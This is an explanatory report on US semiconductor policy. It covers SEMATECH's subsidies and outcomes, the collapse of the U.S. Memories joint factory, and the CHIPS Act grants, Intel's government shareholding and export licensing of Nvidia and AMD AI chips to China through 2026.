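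Rodgers identified another way that money flowed back to members. SEMATECH installed a new etching machine worth $1.5 million at an Intel factory free of charge, paid $700,000 towards the installation and paid Intel $1.2 million to evaluate it. The total of $3.4 million equalled 23 percent of Intel's yearly dues, which implies dues of almost $15 million, close to the maximum. Intel did work for some of this money, and testing machines in a real factory was useful, so Rodgers went too far in calling it a kickback. But the payments do mean that the official matching figures overstated what some members gave up. Reason tried to obtain SEMATECH's audited annual reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials replied that the act did not apply, because SEMATECH counted as a contractor and not a government agency.

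Technical progress was harder to judge. SEMATECH set its own milestones in yearly plans, which DARPA approved. The milestones were based on the width of the finest lines on a chip, measured in microns (millionths of a metre). Narrower lines let a company fit more components on each chip.

| Phase | Line width | Aim | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 micron | Show that the plant could match current technology | March 1989 |
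| Two | 0.5 micron | Draw level with Japan | 1990 |
| Three | 0.35 micron | Regain world leadership | January 1993 |

In 1989 SEMATECH moved the third deadline from the end of 1992 to the middle of 1993, then met it early. The first milestone was a modest achievement because other American companies had been selling chips with 0.8-micron lines since 1986. Reaching the third milestone did not restore American leadership. GAO expected American firms to match the Japanese in equipment by the end of 1992 but still pay more for each working chip, because more of their chips failed. It concluded that the original mission had been unrealistic for a consortium with $200 million a year.

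SEMATECH's members did more than the government to police its projects. Their senior executives complained when important work fell behind, and in 1990 SEMATECH began keeping a master list of what each project had to deliver and when. SEMATECH cut its active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992.

Congress had also created an advisory council of officials and business people to oversee SEMATECH. Almost two years later the council still had not met, because the Secretary of Defense had not sent the president the names of its seven members from outside government. The Pentagon issued the council's first annual report anyway, in May 1989. A Commerce Department official had prepared it, and it recommended continuing the funding.

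### Companies that left and companies that never joined

Three of the fourteen founders left. GAO says LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, while Benzmiller dates all three resignations to 1990. The two years' notice for leaving could explain the difference. CSIS says that companies with different goals clashed in the early years and that there was friction with suppliers.

SEMATECH did not attract other American chip companies to replace them. Moore called this one of its disappointments, since many new chip companies had started in those years. In 1992 GAO interviewed executives at ten companies that had not joined. Most said they were too small to afford the minimum dues. They generally said their own companies had benefited slightly at most, although five of the ten thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately.

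Rodgers, whose company was one of the ten, accused SEMATECH of harming non-members. In 1989 Cypress engineers visited Westech, a maker of machines that polish wafers, and noticed a machine in a back room that they were not allowed to look at. The following year, Rodgers learned why while serving as an expert witness in a tax dispute between SEMATECH and its home county. SEMATECH's contract with Westech gave members the exclusive right to buy the new equipment for a year after its normal introduction. A SEMATECH spokesman defended such clauses, saying companies that had paid for the technology should have the first chance to use it.

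Both sides had a point. If outsiders could buy the same machines on the same day, a company would have little reason to pay dues. But half the money was public, so the government was helping to pay for members' one-year advantage over small American competitors. Congress had justified the funding partly by its benefits to other companies. SEMATECH changed the clause in 1991, after suppliers made clear they needed to sell worldwide. Members kept the right to order and receive new equipment first, but suppliers could sell it to anyone, including Japanese chip makers, once it was ready for the market.

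### The end of federal money

Federal funding was due to end after five years, but SEMATECH asked for more, which Moore blamed on its slow start. In 1992 DARPA proposed cutting the grant to $80 million for one more year, then spending the same amount each year on the chip research that best suited military needs, whoever did it. SEMATECH wanted to continue with research that companies could use within two or three years, and feared that DARPA would prefer work that took ten years.

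Nobody had decided in advance how to tell when the subsidy should stop. GAO offered several tests, such as whether American companies had caught up with Japanese ones. SEMATECH officials suggested that the government keep paying until one of the largest members withdrew because it no longer benefited enough. That test would have let the companies receiving the subsidy decide when it ended.

Congress extended the funding, but in 1994 Spencer announced that SEMATECH would not ask for more, and the grants stopped at the end of 1996. Moore recalled that this surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own." SEMATECH admitted foreign companies the same year, including Philips, Hyundai and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. CSIS considers the loss of public money a long-term weakness, because SEMATECH shrank and paid less attention to the needs of American companies.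 It points out that IMEC, a similar centre in Belgium, still gets about a quarter of its budget from public funds.

Benzmiller argues that the Pentagon received nothing tangible for its money. DARPA had repeatedly asked for work on specialised chips and advanced lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto wafers. SEMATECH set its own priorities, as Congress had intended, and DARPA could not make it do this work. Still, DARPA told GAO that it supported SEMATECH because national security depended on a strong commercial chip industry. By that standard, the Pentagon's return depends on whether SEMATECH strengthened the industry.

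### Members' research spending

Economists first tried to answer this by looking at members' own research spending. Irwin and Peter Klenow tested two explanations in a 1996 article. SEMATECH might have committed companies to research that would benefit everyone but that each would rather leave to others, in which case members' total spending should have risen. Or it might have helped them share results and avoid duplicating work, in which case spending should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow found that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which supported the second explanation. This finding also weakened the case for a subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to fund the sharing themselves.

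Flamm thought the study's data and analysis had problems. Using a modified method, Flamm compared research spending as a share of sales in member and non-member companies, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for industry conditions. The difference was about zero. The result also depends on how members recorded their SEMATECH dues, which Flamm had not settled.

Flamm's more important point was that the spending figures could not show whether SEMATECH was worth having. Suppose two companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine. If they run one test together, their combined spending falls from $20 million to $10 million, but they learn just as much. A rise could also be good, if the consortium was paying for valuable work that no company would have done alone.

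By the early 2000s, members were reporting returns of 20 to 1 on their research investment, according to CSIS. That figure is hard to take at face value because the companies were judging their own decision to join. It also covers only the benefits to members, which would not by themselves justify spending public money. Members kept paying after the subsidy ended, which is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them.

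### Alliances between companies

Whetsell, Leiblein and Wagner looked for an effect on technology, using data on chip companies worldwide from 1986 to 2001 and their alliances, such as joint development projects and licensing deals. They left out ties between SEMATECH members that existed only through the consortium. For each company, they measured how well connected it was to other well-connected companies and the narrowest lines it could make on a chip.

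Between 1992 and 1995, members led non-members in line width by 19 points on a scale of about 100. When the researchers also controlled for alliances, the gap shrank to 10 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that SEMATECH improved its members' technology largely by making them better connected, which fits what Moore and others said about the value of talking. But membership was not random, and large companies with advanced factories attract partners anyway. The study controlled for company size and nationality, which may not capture everything that set the founders apart.

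A second study, *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019), followed the alliances of 451 organisations between 1987 and 1999. SEMATECH members were more likely than others to form alliances from 1987 to 1990 and from 1991 to 1993. After that the difference disappeared, and the estimate for 1995 to 1997 was negative, though not significant at the usual level. The researchers claim only an association, and the early years were also when the industry was most worried about Japan, which would have pushed companies towards alliances even without a consortium.

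### What else changed

CSIS credits SEMATECH with a central part in the industry's recovery. American companies' share of the world chip market rose from 43 percent in 1988 to 48 percent by 1994, while Japanese companies' share fell from 46 percent to 36 percent. American equipment makers caught up with their Japanese competitors in 1992. Japan's lead in yield, the proportion of chips that work, fell from 50 percent in 1985 to 9 percent in 1991.

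SEMATECH cannot account for all of this. It installed its first manufacturing equipment in October 1988 and turned to the suppliers in 1989, so some of the improvement in yields since 1985 may have happened before it could have had any effect. Its contracts with suppliers also came to only a little over $100 million a year, while American chip makers were buying several billion dollars' worth of equipment and materials.

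Market shares also move with exchange rates. Suppose Japanese firms sell 2.6 trillion yen of chips and American firms sell $10 billion. At 260 yen to the dollar, each side has half the market. If the dollar falls to 130 yen, the same Japanese sales are worth $20 billion and the American share drops to a third. Reason's article adjusts for this and reports that the American share held steady at about 35 percent from 1987 and began to rise in 1990.

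Trade policy changed at the same time. Under the 1986 agreement, MITI pressed Japanese companies to buy foreign chips, and minimum prices protected American sellers of memory from the cheapest imports. CSIS attributes the recovery to joint research, trade policy and the companies' own investment, which it compares to the three legs of a stool, and thinks it pointless to ask which was most important. But the question matters to anyone considering funding a research consortium without similar trade policy and company investment.

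The companies had also changed what they made. Intel had left DRAMs for microprocessors, which compete on design more than on manufacturing cost. In about 1991 American firms had 48 percent of the market for complex logic chips, such as microprocessors, while Japanese firms had 62 percent of the market for standard memory chips. SEMATECH had built its first production lines around standard memory chips. Many of the most profitable American chip companies were young firms outside SEMATECH, such as Xilinx and Altera, and most of them hired other companies to make their chips. Six of the eight largest American chip makers, all SEMATECH members, had lost money the year before.

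That comparison is not quite fair to SEMATECH either. Its members included most of the large, older companies that had suffered in the slump, and they might have done worse without it. A study also cannot simply compare members with non-members. If a supplier improved a machine with SEMATECH's money and later sold it to Cypress, the benefit would show up in Cypress's results even though Cypress had paid no dues.

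## U.S. Memories: a joint factory that was never built

In June 1989 seven American companies announced that they would make memory chips together in the United States. Their new company, U.S. Memories, needed about $1 billion and hoped that computer makers would both buy its shares and promise to buy its chips. Its president closed it in January 1990, before it had built a factory, because no company outside the original seven had agreed to invest.

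The seven were the computer makers IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard and the chip makers Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor and LSI Logic. All of them belonged to SEMATECH, whose planners had considered a joint DRAM factory and dropped the idea. The shortage of 1988 revived it, because computer makers saw how much they depended on Japanese suppliers, several of which also sold computers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip Consortium Escalates Global Industrial Race* (1989), IBM's president, Jack Kuehler, told a Senate subcommittee that the company was also concerned about the "essential infrastructure" of chips, tools and test equipment. IBM made chips for itself, but its orders alone could not sustain an entire American equipment industry.

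### A smaller attempt in 1988

Pierre Lamond, a venture capitalist who had co-founded National Semiconductor, had already tried something similar. During the shortage he proposed a memory maker called Megaram, which would raise $15 million from investors. Computer makers would guarantee the leases on its first $125 million of plant and equipment, and pay only if Megaram could not. He approached Apple, Sun Microsystems, Compaq and Digital, which had all been hurt by the shortage. They showed a lot of interest, but by October 1988 it was clear that none would sign. Lamond gave up and complained that chip users were "not willing to put their money where their mouth is", as the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Make Memory Chips in U.S. Fails* reported.

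Lamond later told the trade magazine Electronics, for its September 1989 report on U.S. Memories, that the risk had been too great for these companies. Some were big customers of Japanese chip makers and did not want to spoil the relationship. Someone close to U.S. Memories told the magazine that Megaram had lacked weight. Digital's decisions give that some support, since it turned Lamond down but joined U.S. Memories once IBM backed it.

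### What IBM offered and what members had to promise

In March 1989 Sanford Kane, a vice president at IBM, told several chip makers that IBM would license its DRAM technology to a group of American companies. Kane left IBM to run the venture, U.S. Memories. Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry* describes a plan for four plants making four-megabit DRAMs, the newest generation, with the first chips due in 1991.

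The licence covered IBM's four-megabit and 16-megabit chips, so U.S. Memories would not have to pay for developing either. It also included a process for eight-inch wafers, when most competitors used six-inch ones. An eight-inch wafer has almost 80 percent more area and, according to Kane, costs only a little more to process.

The members were to buy $500 million in shares, and U.S. Memories would borrow the other $500 million. Tech Monitor reported in June 1989 that members would receive chips in proportion to their investment and would have to buy a minimum number. Together these commitments would cover half of the output, and Kane expected them to keep the factories busy even in a slump.

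The shareholding rules made outside investment essential. Chip users were to hold 70 percent of the shares and chip makers 30 percent, and the September terms limited each company's stake to between 1 and 10 percent. To reach the $500 million target, users had to supply $350 million. IBM, Digital and Hewlett-Packard could invest at most $50 million each, so the remaining $200 million had to come from at least four other users. At the launch, each founder had put up $50,000.

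### Why each buyer preferred to wait

A computer maker could benefit from U.S. Memories without joining it. For example, with invented prices, if a company buys 10 million memory chips a year and the new factories add enough supply to lower the market price by 20 cents, the company saves $2 million a year whether or not it has invested. If it joins, it must also buy, say, 2 million chips from U.S. Memories. If those cost $1 more than Japanese chips, the extra $2 million cancels the savings, and the company still has at least $5 million tied up in shares. It does better if its competitors join and it stays out, but if every buyer reasons this way, nobody builds the factory.

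Membership would be worth more in a shortage. A personal computer of the time used about 150 memory chips, so 2 million chips were enough for roughly 13,000 machines. A member could ship those machines while an outsider might be waiting for parts. But critics feared that the big companies would keep the chips for themselves, so Kane promised that enough would be left over for companies too small to invest. That promise weakened the advantage of membership and gave outsiders less reason to join.

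Nobody settled what members would pay for their chips. Matt Crugnale, a market consultant, thought the venture was about four years behind the leading producers and could survive only by charging more than they did. He compared it to buying American oil for strategic reasons and called the investment "the price to play the game". Kane said that members would "absolutely not" subsidise the company and called the idea of a minimum price "nonsense". His position was attractive to buyers, but if prices fell below the factory's costs, members would still pay, either through expensive chips or through losses on their shares.

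### Falling prices and missing investors

Memory was already getting cheaper when the companies announced the plan. The price of a one-megabit DRAM fell from $40 in June 1988 to $14 in June 1989. Some companies also called the plan too ambitious and too constraining.

By late November no new sponsor had joined, and Apple, Sun and Compaq had decided not to. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology Competition* (1989) attributes this partly to growing confidence in Japanese suppliers. Sun, for instance, had close ties with Fujitsu and wanted Asian companies to use its operating system. Jeffrey Hart, a political scientist, told the newspaper of "quiet pressure" from Japan to stay out of U.S. Memories, but the article names no company that gave in to it. Lamond's account of buyers who feared upsetting their suppliers is closer to first-hand evidence, and that fear could have kept companies away even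 if no Japanese firm had pressured them.

T.J. Rodgers of Cypress, the critic of SEMATECH, said Cypress could make advanced memory chips alone if IBM gave it the same technology as U.S. Memories. In November IBM was discussing this with both Cypress and Micron. The talks were prudent for IBM, but they meant that a chip maker might get the most valuable part of the venture, IBM's technology, without paying for the rest.

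Kane invited companies outside the electronics industry to invest and lowered the target for the initial capital. In December he said that $300 million would be enough to start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories May Extend Deadline* (1989). The venture had raised about $170 million, all from the founders, an average of about $24 million each. That was about half of what the original rules allowed them to invest, so they were holding back too. According to Tech Monitor, the New York Times reported that at least one founder wanted to leave as demand for computers fell. Kane announced the end of the venture on 15 January 1990.

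### The antitrust question

American antitrust law did not ban joint factories outright, but the 1984 law that spared SEMATECH's members triple damages covered only joint research. A rival that won a suit against a production venture could therefore collect triple its losses, and it could collect the full amount from any one member. If the rival proved a loss of $20 million, for example, a member that had invested only $5 million could owe $60 million.

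The threat of lawsuits was real. Rodgers told Congress in the summer of 1989 that Cypress would sue if U.S. Memories started making static RAMs, a faster kind of memory chip that Cypress sold. Gordon Moore testified that Intel would be nervous about going ahead without legal protection. Small computer makers might also have sued over access to chips. Larry Boes, an antitrust lawyer, wanted officials to oversee the venture's prices, membership and the order in which it served customers. Kane called regulation "an absurd notion" for a company entering a market where American producers held at most 10 percent.

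Antitrust worries may also have shaped the plan. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times in July 1989 pointed out that rivals could break the law merely by discussing their future investments. It suggested that fear of breaking the law might explain why U.S. Memories would build new plants instead of using members' spare capacity, and why investors would have no access to its technology. The article offered no evidence for this, and IBM may simply have wanted to keep its process away from competitors.

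Several bills in the House of Representatives would have helped. Tom Campbell's would have let a manufacturing consortium apply to the Justice Department for a certificate protecting it from all money damages if it showed that it would not harm competition. A court could still order it to stop. Other bills would have extended the 1984 rule to manufacturing. Kane doubted that Congress could pass anything within a year and said that if the venture had to wait for a law, "you could kiss the whole idea goodbye". Kane planned to proceed on a favourable opinion from the company's lawyers instead.

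Congress took the more modest approach in June 1993, almost three and a half years after the venture closed, when it extended the 1984 rule to joint production through the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*. Companies that notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of a production venture would owe only actual damages if they lost an antitrust suit. Courts would judge the venture by the "rule of reason", the same test they used for joint research.

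An earlier law probably would not have saved U.S. Memories. The founders raised $170 million without one, and accounts of the collapse mostly attribute it to falling prices and the lack of investors. Apple, Compaq and Sun were also willing to consider joint production elsewhere. According to a report that Tech Monitor relayed after the failure, they had been talking since the autumn of 1989 with three other companies about a venture to develop and make large flat screens, which would presumably have faced the same antitrust risk. But legal uncertainty probably made investors even harder to recruit, especially companies considering a small stake.

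### The commitments compared with SEMATECH's

The same seven companies had accepted SEMATECH's terms two years earlier. The amounts for U.S. Memories in this table assume the original $500 million target:

| | SEMATECH | U.S. Memories |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per company | $1 million to $15 million a year | $5 million to $50 million in shares |
| Required purchases | None | A minimum number of chips |
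| Government money | About half of the costs | None |
| Main benefit for members | Shared research and early access to new machines | A share of the chips and any profits |
| Damages if a member lost an antitrust suit | Actual harm | Three times the harm |

U.S. Memories and SEMATECH asked companies for similar amounts. SEMATECH's members promised four years of support, which came to between $4 million and $60 million each. Investors in U.S. Memories might also have earned a return, while SEMATECH's dues bought no share of any profits. But the government matched what companies paid to SEMATECH. Kane would have liked federal loan guarantees for U.S. Memories, partly because American companies paid about five percentage points more for capital than Japanese ones, a difference of $25 million a year on $500 million of debt. He decided not to spend months lobbying for them, and executives at Texas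 Instruments and Motorola opposed them as a dangerous precedent.

The purchase promise was probably the bigger obstacle. SEMATECH members could ignore research they found useless and buy whatever machines they liked, but members of U.S. Memories would have had to put the venture's chips in their own computers, even if a rival was using cheaper or better ones. Herbert Fusfeld, who directed a centre for science and technology policy at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, called this "a very risky strategic move". Leaving would also have been harder, because an investor in a half-finished factory might have found nobody to buy its shares, whereas SEMATECH's members could stop paying after giving notice.

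### Was it simply a bad investment?

Companies may also have stayed out because they expected to lose money. Chip makers typically needed about $1.25 of investment for each dollar of yearly sales, so Kane's goal of $1 billion in sales required $1.25 billion, more than the venture planned to raise. Only 30 to 35 percent of manufacturers' four-megabit chips worked at the time, compared with at least 50 percent in the first runs of earlier generations. Kane said IBM's process would do well, but IBM was the only company making DRAMs on eight-inch wafers. Fujitsu was putting $680 million into a single DRAM plant in Britain.

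The companies that knew the business best also declined. Texas Instruments, Micron and Motorola (which had left DRAMs in 1985 and later returned) said they supported the idea but would not invest. Pat Weber, who ran Texas Instruments' chip business, preferred to spend the money where it could be managed more efficiently. Investing would have helped a competitor, so these companies' refusal does not prove the plan was unsound. In the Los Angeles Times' *Taking a Gamble on U.S. Memories* (1989), Moore gave a reason to try it anyway. He said that no chip maker that had left the business would return alone, because of the cost and risk, and that the users had an interest in sharing both.

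Computer makers refused to commit to Megaram even at the height of the shortage, which is the best evidence that low prices were not the only reason for buyers' reluctance. But they may have expected the shortage to end before a new factory could help them. U.S. Memories would not have shipped a chip until 1991. It also hoped for only 5 to 10 percent of the world market for four-megabit chips, which might not have lowered prices much. In that case, the factory would have brought little benefit to the members paying for it or to outsiders, who would have paid nothing.

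Both explanations probably apply. A factory that promised high profits would have found investors whether or not other buyers joined, but a weak investment needed a shared commitment, and nobody wanted to commit first.

The founders soon found other ways to get memory chips. A week after the collapse, Intel agreed to sell DRAMs made by NMB Semiconductor, a Japanese company, under its own name. Two days later IBM and Siemens of West Germany agreed to develop a 64-megabit chip and split the cost equally. Intel and IBM said they would have made these deals even if U.S. Memories had succeeded. IBM also licensed its four-megabit design to Micron. By 2002 Micron was the world's second-largest DRAM maker, according to The Globalist's *Memory Loss* (2002), while the third-largest, Hynix of South Korea, was going broke.

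## Chip subsidies and export licences since 2022

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52 billion, according to CSIS, including about $39 billion for chip factories in the United States and $11 billion for research. Companies that took the grants accepted limits on what they could build in China and agreed to share unusually high profits with the government. Since 2025 the Trump administration has given up some of those terms in exchange for a 10% stake in Intel. It has also let Nvidia and AMD, which design the chips that train AI models, sell restricted chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

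### What the grants required

In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion, more than nine times what the federal government had spent on SEMATECH. TSMC was to receive up to $6.6 billion, Micron about $6.2 billion and Samsung about $4.7 billion. Commerce paid in instalments as each company met milestones for its new factories.

The main security condition barred companies that took a grant from expanding their advanced chip production in China by more than 5 percent, or their production of older chips there by more than 10 percent, for ten years. If a company broke this condition, Commerce could demand the whole grant back. South Korea's government asked for a looser limit because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, but Commerce kept the 5 percent limit. A second condition barred recipients from sharing sensitive technology with certain Chinese organisations.

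This promise was better designed than most of those from the 1980s. It specified a number, a period and a penalty, which fell only on the company that broke the promise. Compliance was also fairly easy to check, since a chip maker can't easily hide a new production line.

The profit-sharing rule applied to grants above $150 million. If a factory earned much more than the company had forecast, the company would pay the government part of the excess, up to 75 percent of the grant. Intel could have owed at most about $5.9 billion, but it was losing money at the time, so the government was unlikely to collect soon.

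### The research centre that lost its money

The act also created the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the part that most resembled SEMATECH. CSIS had expected it to be much larger than SEMATECH and to work with companies from Europe and Japan, partly because SEMATECH had failed to build a supply chain from American firms alone. The Biden administration set up a non-profit called Natcast to run the centre and promised it billions of dollars for research sites in New York, California and Arizona.

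In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department would take back $7.4 billion from Natcast. He argued that the previous administration had no legal power to create Natcast and called it a slush fund for political allies. Natcast laid off most of its staff, and a Commerce agency took over its work. In December the department offered up to $150 million of the research money to xLight, a laser company, in exchange for shares.

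CSIS had recommended keeping the centre at a distance from the government, as Congress had done with SEMATECH. That distance became the legal argument against Natcast. SEMATECH was better protected because its members paid half the costs and could carry on alone when the grants stopped. Natcast had members too, but it depended almost entirely on federal money, so one department could close it down.

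### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

Early in August 2025 President Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over Tan's past investments in Chinese companies. The two then met, and on 22 August Intel announced that the government would take 9.9 percent of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion for the shares with money it had already awarded to Intel. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS grant and $3.2 billion came from a related programme to make chips for the military.

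Intel's announcement and its filing with the securities regulator a week later show how the terms changed:

| | Grant of November 2024 | Agreement of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In instalments | The remaining $5.7 billion at once |
| Factory milestones | Required | Removed |
| Profit sharing | Yes | Removed |
| What the government received | Promises about factories | 9.9 percent of Intel's shares |
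| Limits on expansion in China | Yes | Kept |

The government paid $20.47 a share for its Intel stake on a day when the price closed at $24.80, a saving of about $1.9 billion. Lutnick defended the deal as a fair return for taxpayers, who had previously been giving the money away. That is reasonable, and shares are simpler to value than a claim on profits above a forecast. But the grant was meant to get factories built, and the government gave up the milestones that let it withhold money if Intel fell behind. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained little control as a shareholder. The act mentions grants, loans and loan guarantees but not buying shares, so some lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority to make the purchase.

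Intel arguably did not enter this bargain freely. It gave up a tenth of its shares for money the government had already mostly promised it, two weeks after the president demanded its chief executive's resignation. It did get the cash sooner and with fewer conditions.

### An industry that did not ask for this

Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, contrasts the US chip disputes with Japan and China. American chip companies started the dispute with Japan in the 1980s, and the government followed. The industry opposed the 25 percent tariffs that the United States put on Chinese chips in 2018 and its 2019 restrictions on chip sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, though it shared some of the government's worries about China.

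American chip companies' interests had changed since the 1980s, when they were competing with Japanese chip makers in their main markets. By 2019 more than a third of the American industry's revenue came from sales to companies in China. Many firms no longer had factories of their own and paid manufacturers in Asia to make their chips, so a tariff on imports could hit their own products.

The government also changed its methods because tariffs had become less effective. The United States bought few chips directly from the firms it wanted to hurt, but nearly every advanced chip factory used American software or machinery, which Washington could threaten to cut off. The first restrictions on Huawei failed because it bought chips from Taiwan and South Korea instead. The government then barred foreign chip makers from using American tools to supply Huawei.

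In October 2022 the Biden administration applied the same approach to AI by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The SIA, which had once asked for sanctions on Japan, warned in 2023 that new controls risked "harming the U.S. semiconductor ecosystem without advancing national security". China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, quotes the warning.

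Companies' financial incentives affect how well anyone can check compliance. The SIA counted foreign sales in Japan every quarter because its members lost money when those sales fell short. Effective export controls reduce a chip seller's revenue, so the seller has little reason to look hard for customers who break the rules.

### A share of the China sales

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the American limits. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. That summer the administration agreed to license the H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308. In August it emerged that both companies had agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

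Nobody published the terms of the arrangement. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had issued no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned in a filing that such a request could expose it to lawsuits. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies.

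Lawyers raised two main objections to the charge of 15 percent of revenue. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of the cargo and not on the cost of the service. The 15 percent charge has the same weakness because it is based on revenue.

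The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay and that chips from Taiwan might not count as exports from a state. No court had to decide, partly because the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licences.

In December 2025 Trump announced a similar offer for the much more powerful H200, this time for 25 percent. The written rule came out the following month in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau is the part of Commerce that issues export licences. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. It would now consider each one on its merits, if the exporter certified that:

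- American customers would not have to wait longer for chips;
- total shipments to China would be no more than half of what American customers had received of the same product;
- the buyer would screen its own customers, to stop banned organisations from using the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested samples from each shipment.

These conditions did not include a payment, but the laboratory test had to take place in the United States, and the new policy did not cover chips sent to China directly from another country. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States before reaching a Chinese buyer. In the same week, Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, exempting those that would stay in American data centres. This let the government collect its share as an import tax, which the Constitution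 allows.

The laboratory could confirm a chip's speed but not how the buyer used it. The bureau relied for the latter on promises from the exporter and its Chinese customer, and on whatever checks its own staff could make.

### How many chips arrived

The H20 deal produced very little revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, although a few customers had licences. In the next quarter H20 sales were about $50 million, according to an Nvidia earnings call. The government's 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million. AMD sold more, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

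Beijing was a large part of the reason that few H200 chips reached China. It had been discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips so that they would use domestic ones, and it required its own import licences for the H200. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export bureau, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent each had about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

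Their American licences allowed many more chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) gives 75,000 each for about ten companies. Stan also wrote in September that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips, but Nvidia's accounts show that some were not blocked.

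AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. The sales made up about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. Nvidia had assumed no such sales in China in its August forecast.

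On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. The company gave no reason, according to Now Finance's *【對華策略有變？】英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因*, but said its board would set up a committee on national security and export controls.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them by renting computing time in data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that sales of advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever the company was. This requirement did not cover locally owned data centres with Chinese customers.

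Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes how this changed in November 2026. In its account, leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating for supplying computing power to Chinese customers. Reports followed that Commerce had paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export bureau. Huang resigned at the board's request, and Commerce later put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies.

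A few days after the leaks, the government closed most of the loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual detail for a Commerce press release. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, cites newspaper reports that Commerce had favoured a more lenient approach.

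*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule. From 19 November, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. An H200 rates roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between sites that run as one system. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

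The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang 2026) notes that the commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. The Commerce Department, which reportedly wanted a softer rule, will therefore largely decide how strict it is.

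Renting chips to Chinese companies has one security advantage over selling them: an American cloud company can cut off a customer overnight, but Washington cannot recall chips that are already in China. Rhodium considers an arrangement in which Chinese companies could rent through large American cloud providers.

### Can a security rule be for sale?

Some of the conditions on H200 sales reduce the risk. A limit on the number sold restrains China's computing power, and customer checks might keep chips away from the military. Paying the Treasury a quarter of the price does not make the chips any less dangerous, and if they are safe to sell, it is unclear why they need a licence.

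A high enough fee could still discourage sales, but a 25 percent fee leaves Nvidia plenty of reason to sell. Its company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 75 percent in mid-2026. At that margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 costs $7,500 to make, so Nvidia would have $15,000 left after paying a $7,500 fee. The government also now earns more when Nvidia earns more.

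The Steady State and Jenkins (2026) argue in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* that a government that relaxes controls for business reasons has to explain whose interests it is serving. Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. The United States has also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling advanced chip-making machines to China, a request that is harder to make while American companies can buy exceptions to US controls.

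The best argument for selling has nothing to do with the fee. Huang and others hold that tight controls push China to make its own chips, while sales keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium modelled a version of this question. The table gives its estimates for 2030 of how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies:

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
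|---|---|---|
| Washington makes deals over access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Washington enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

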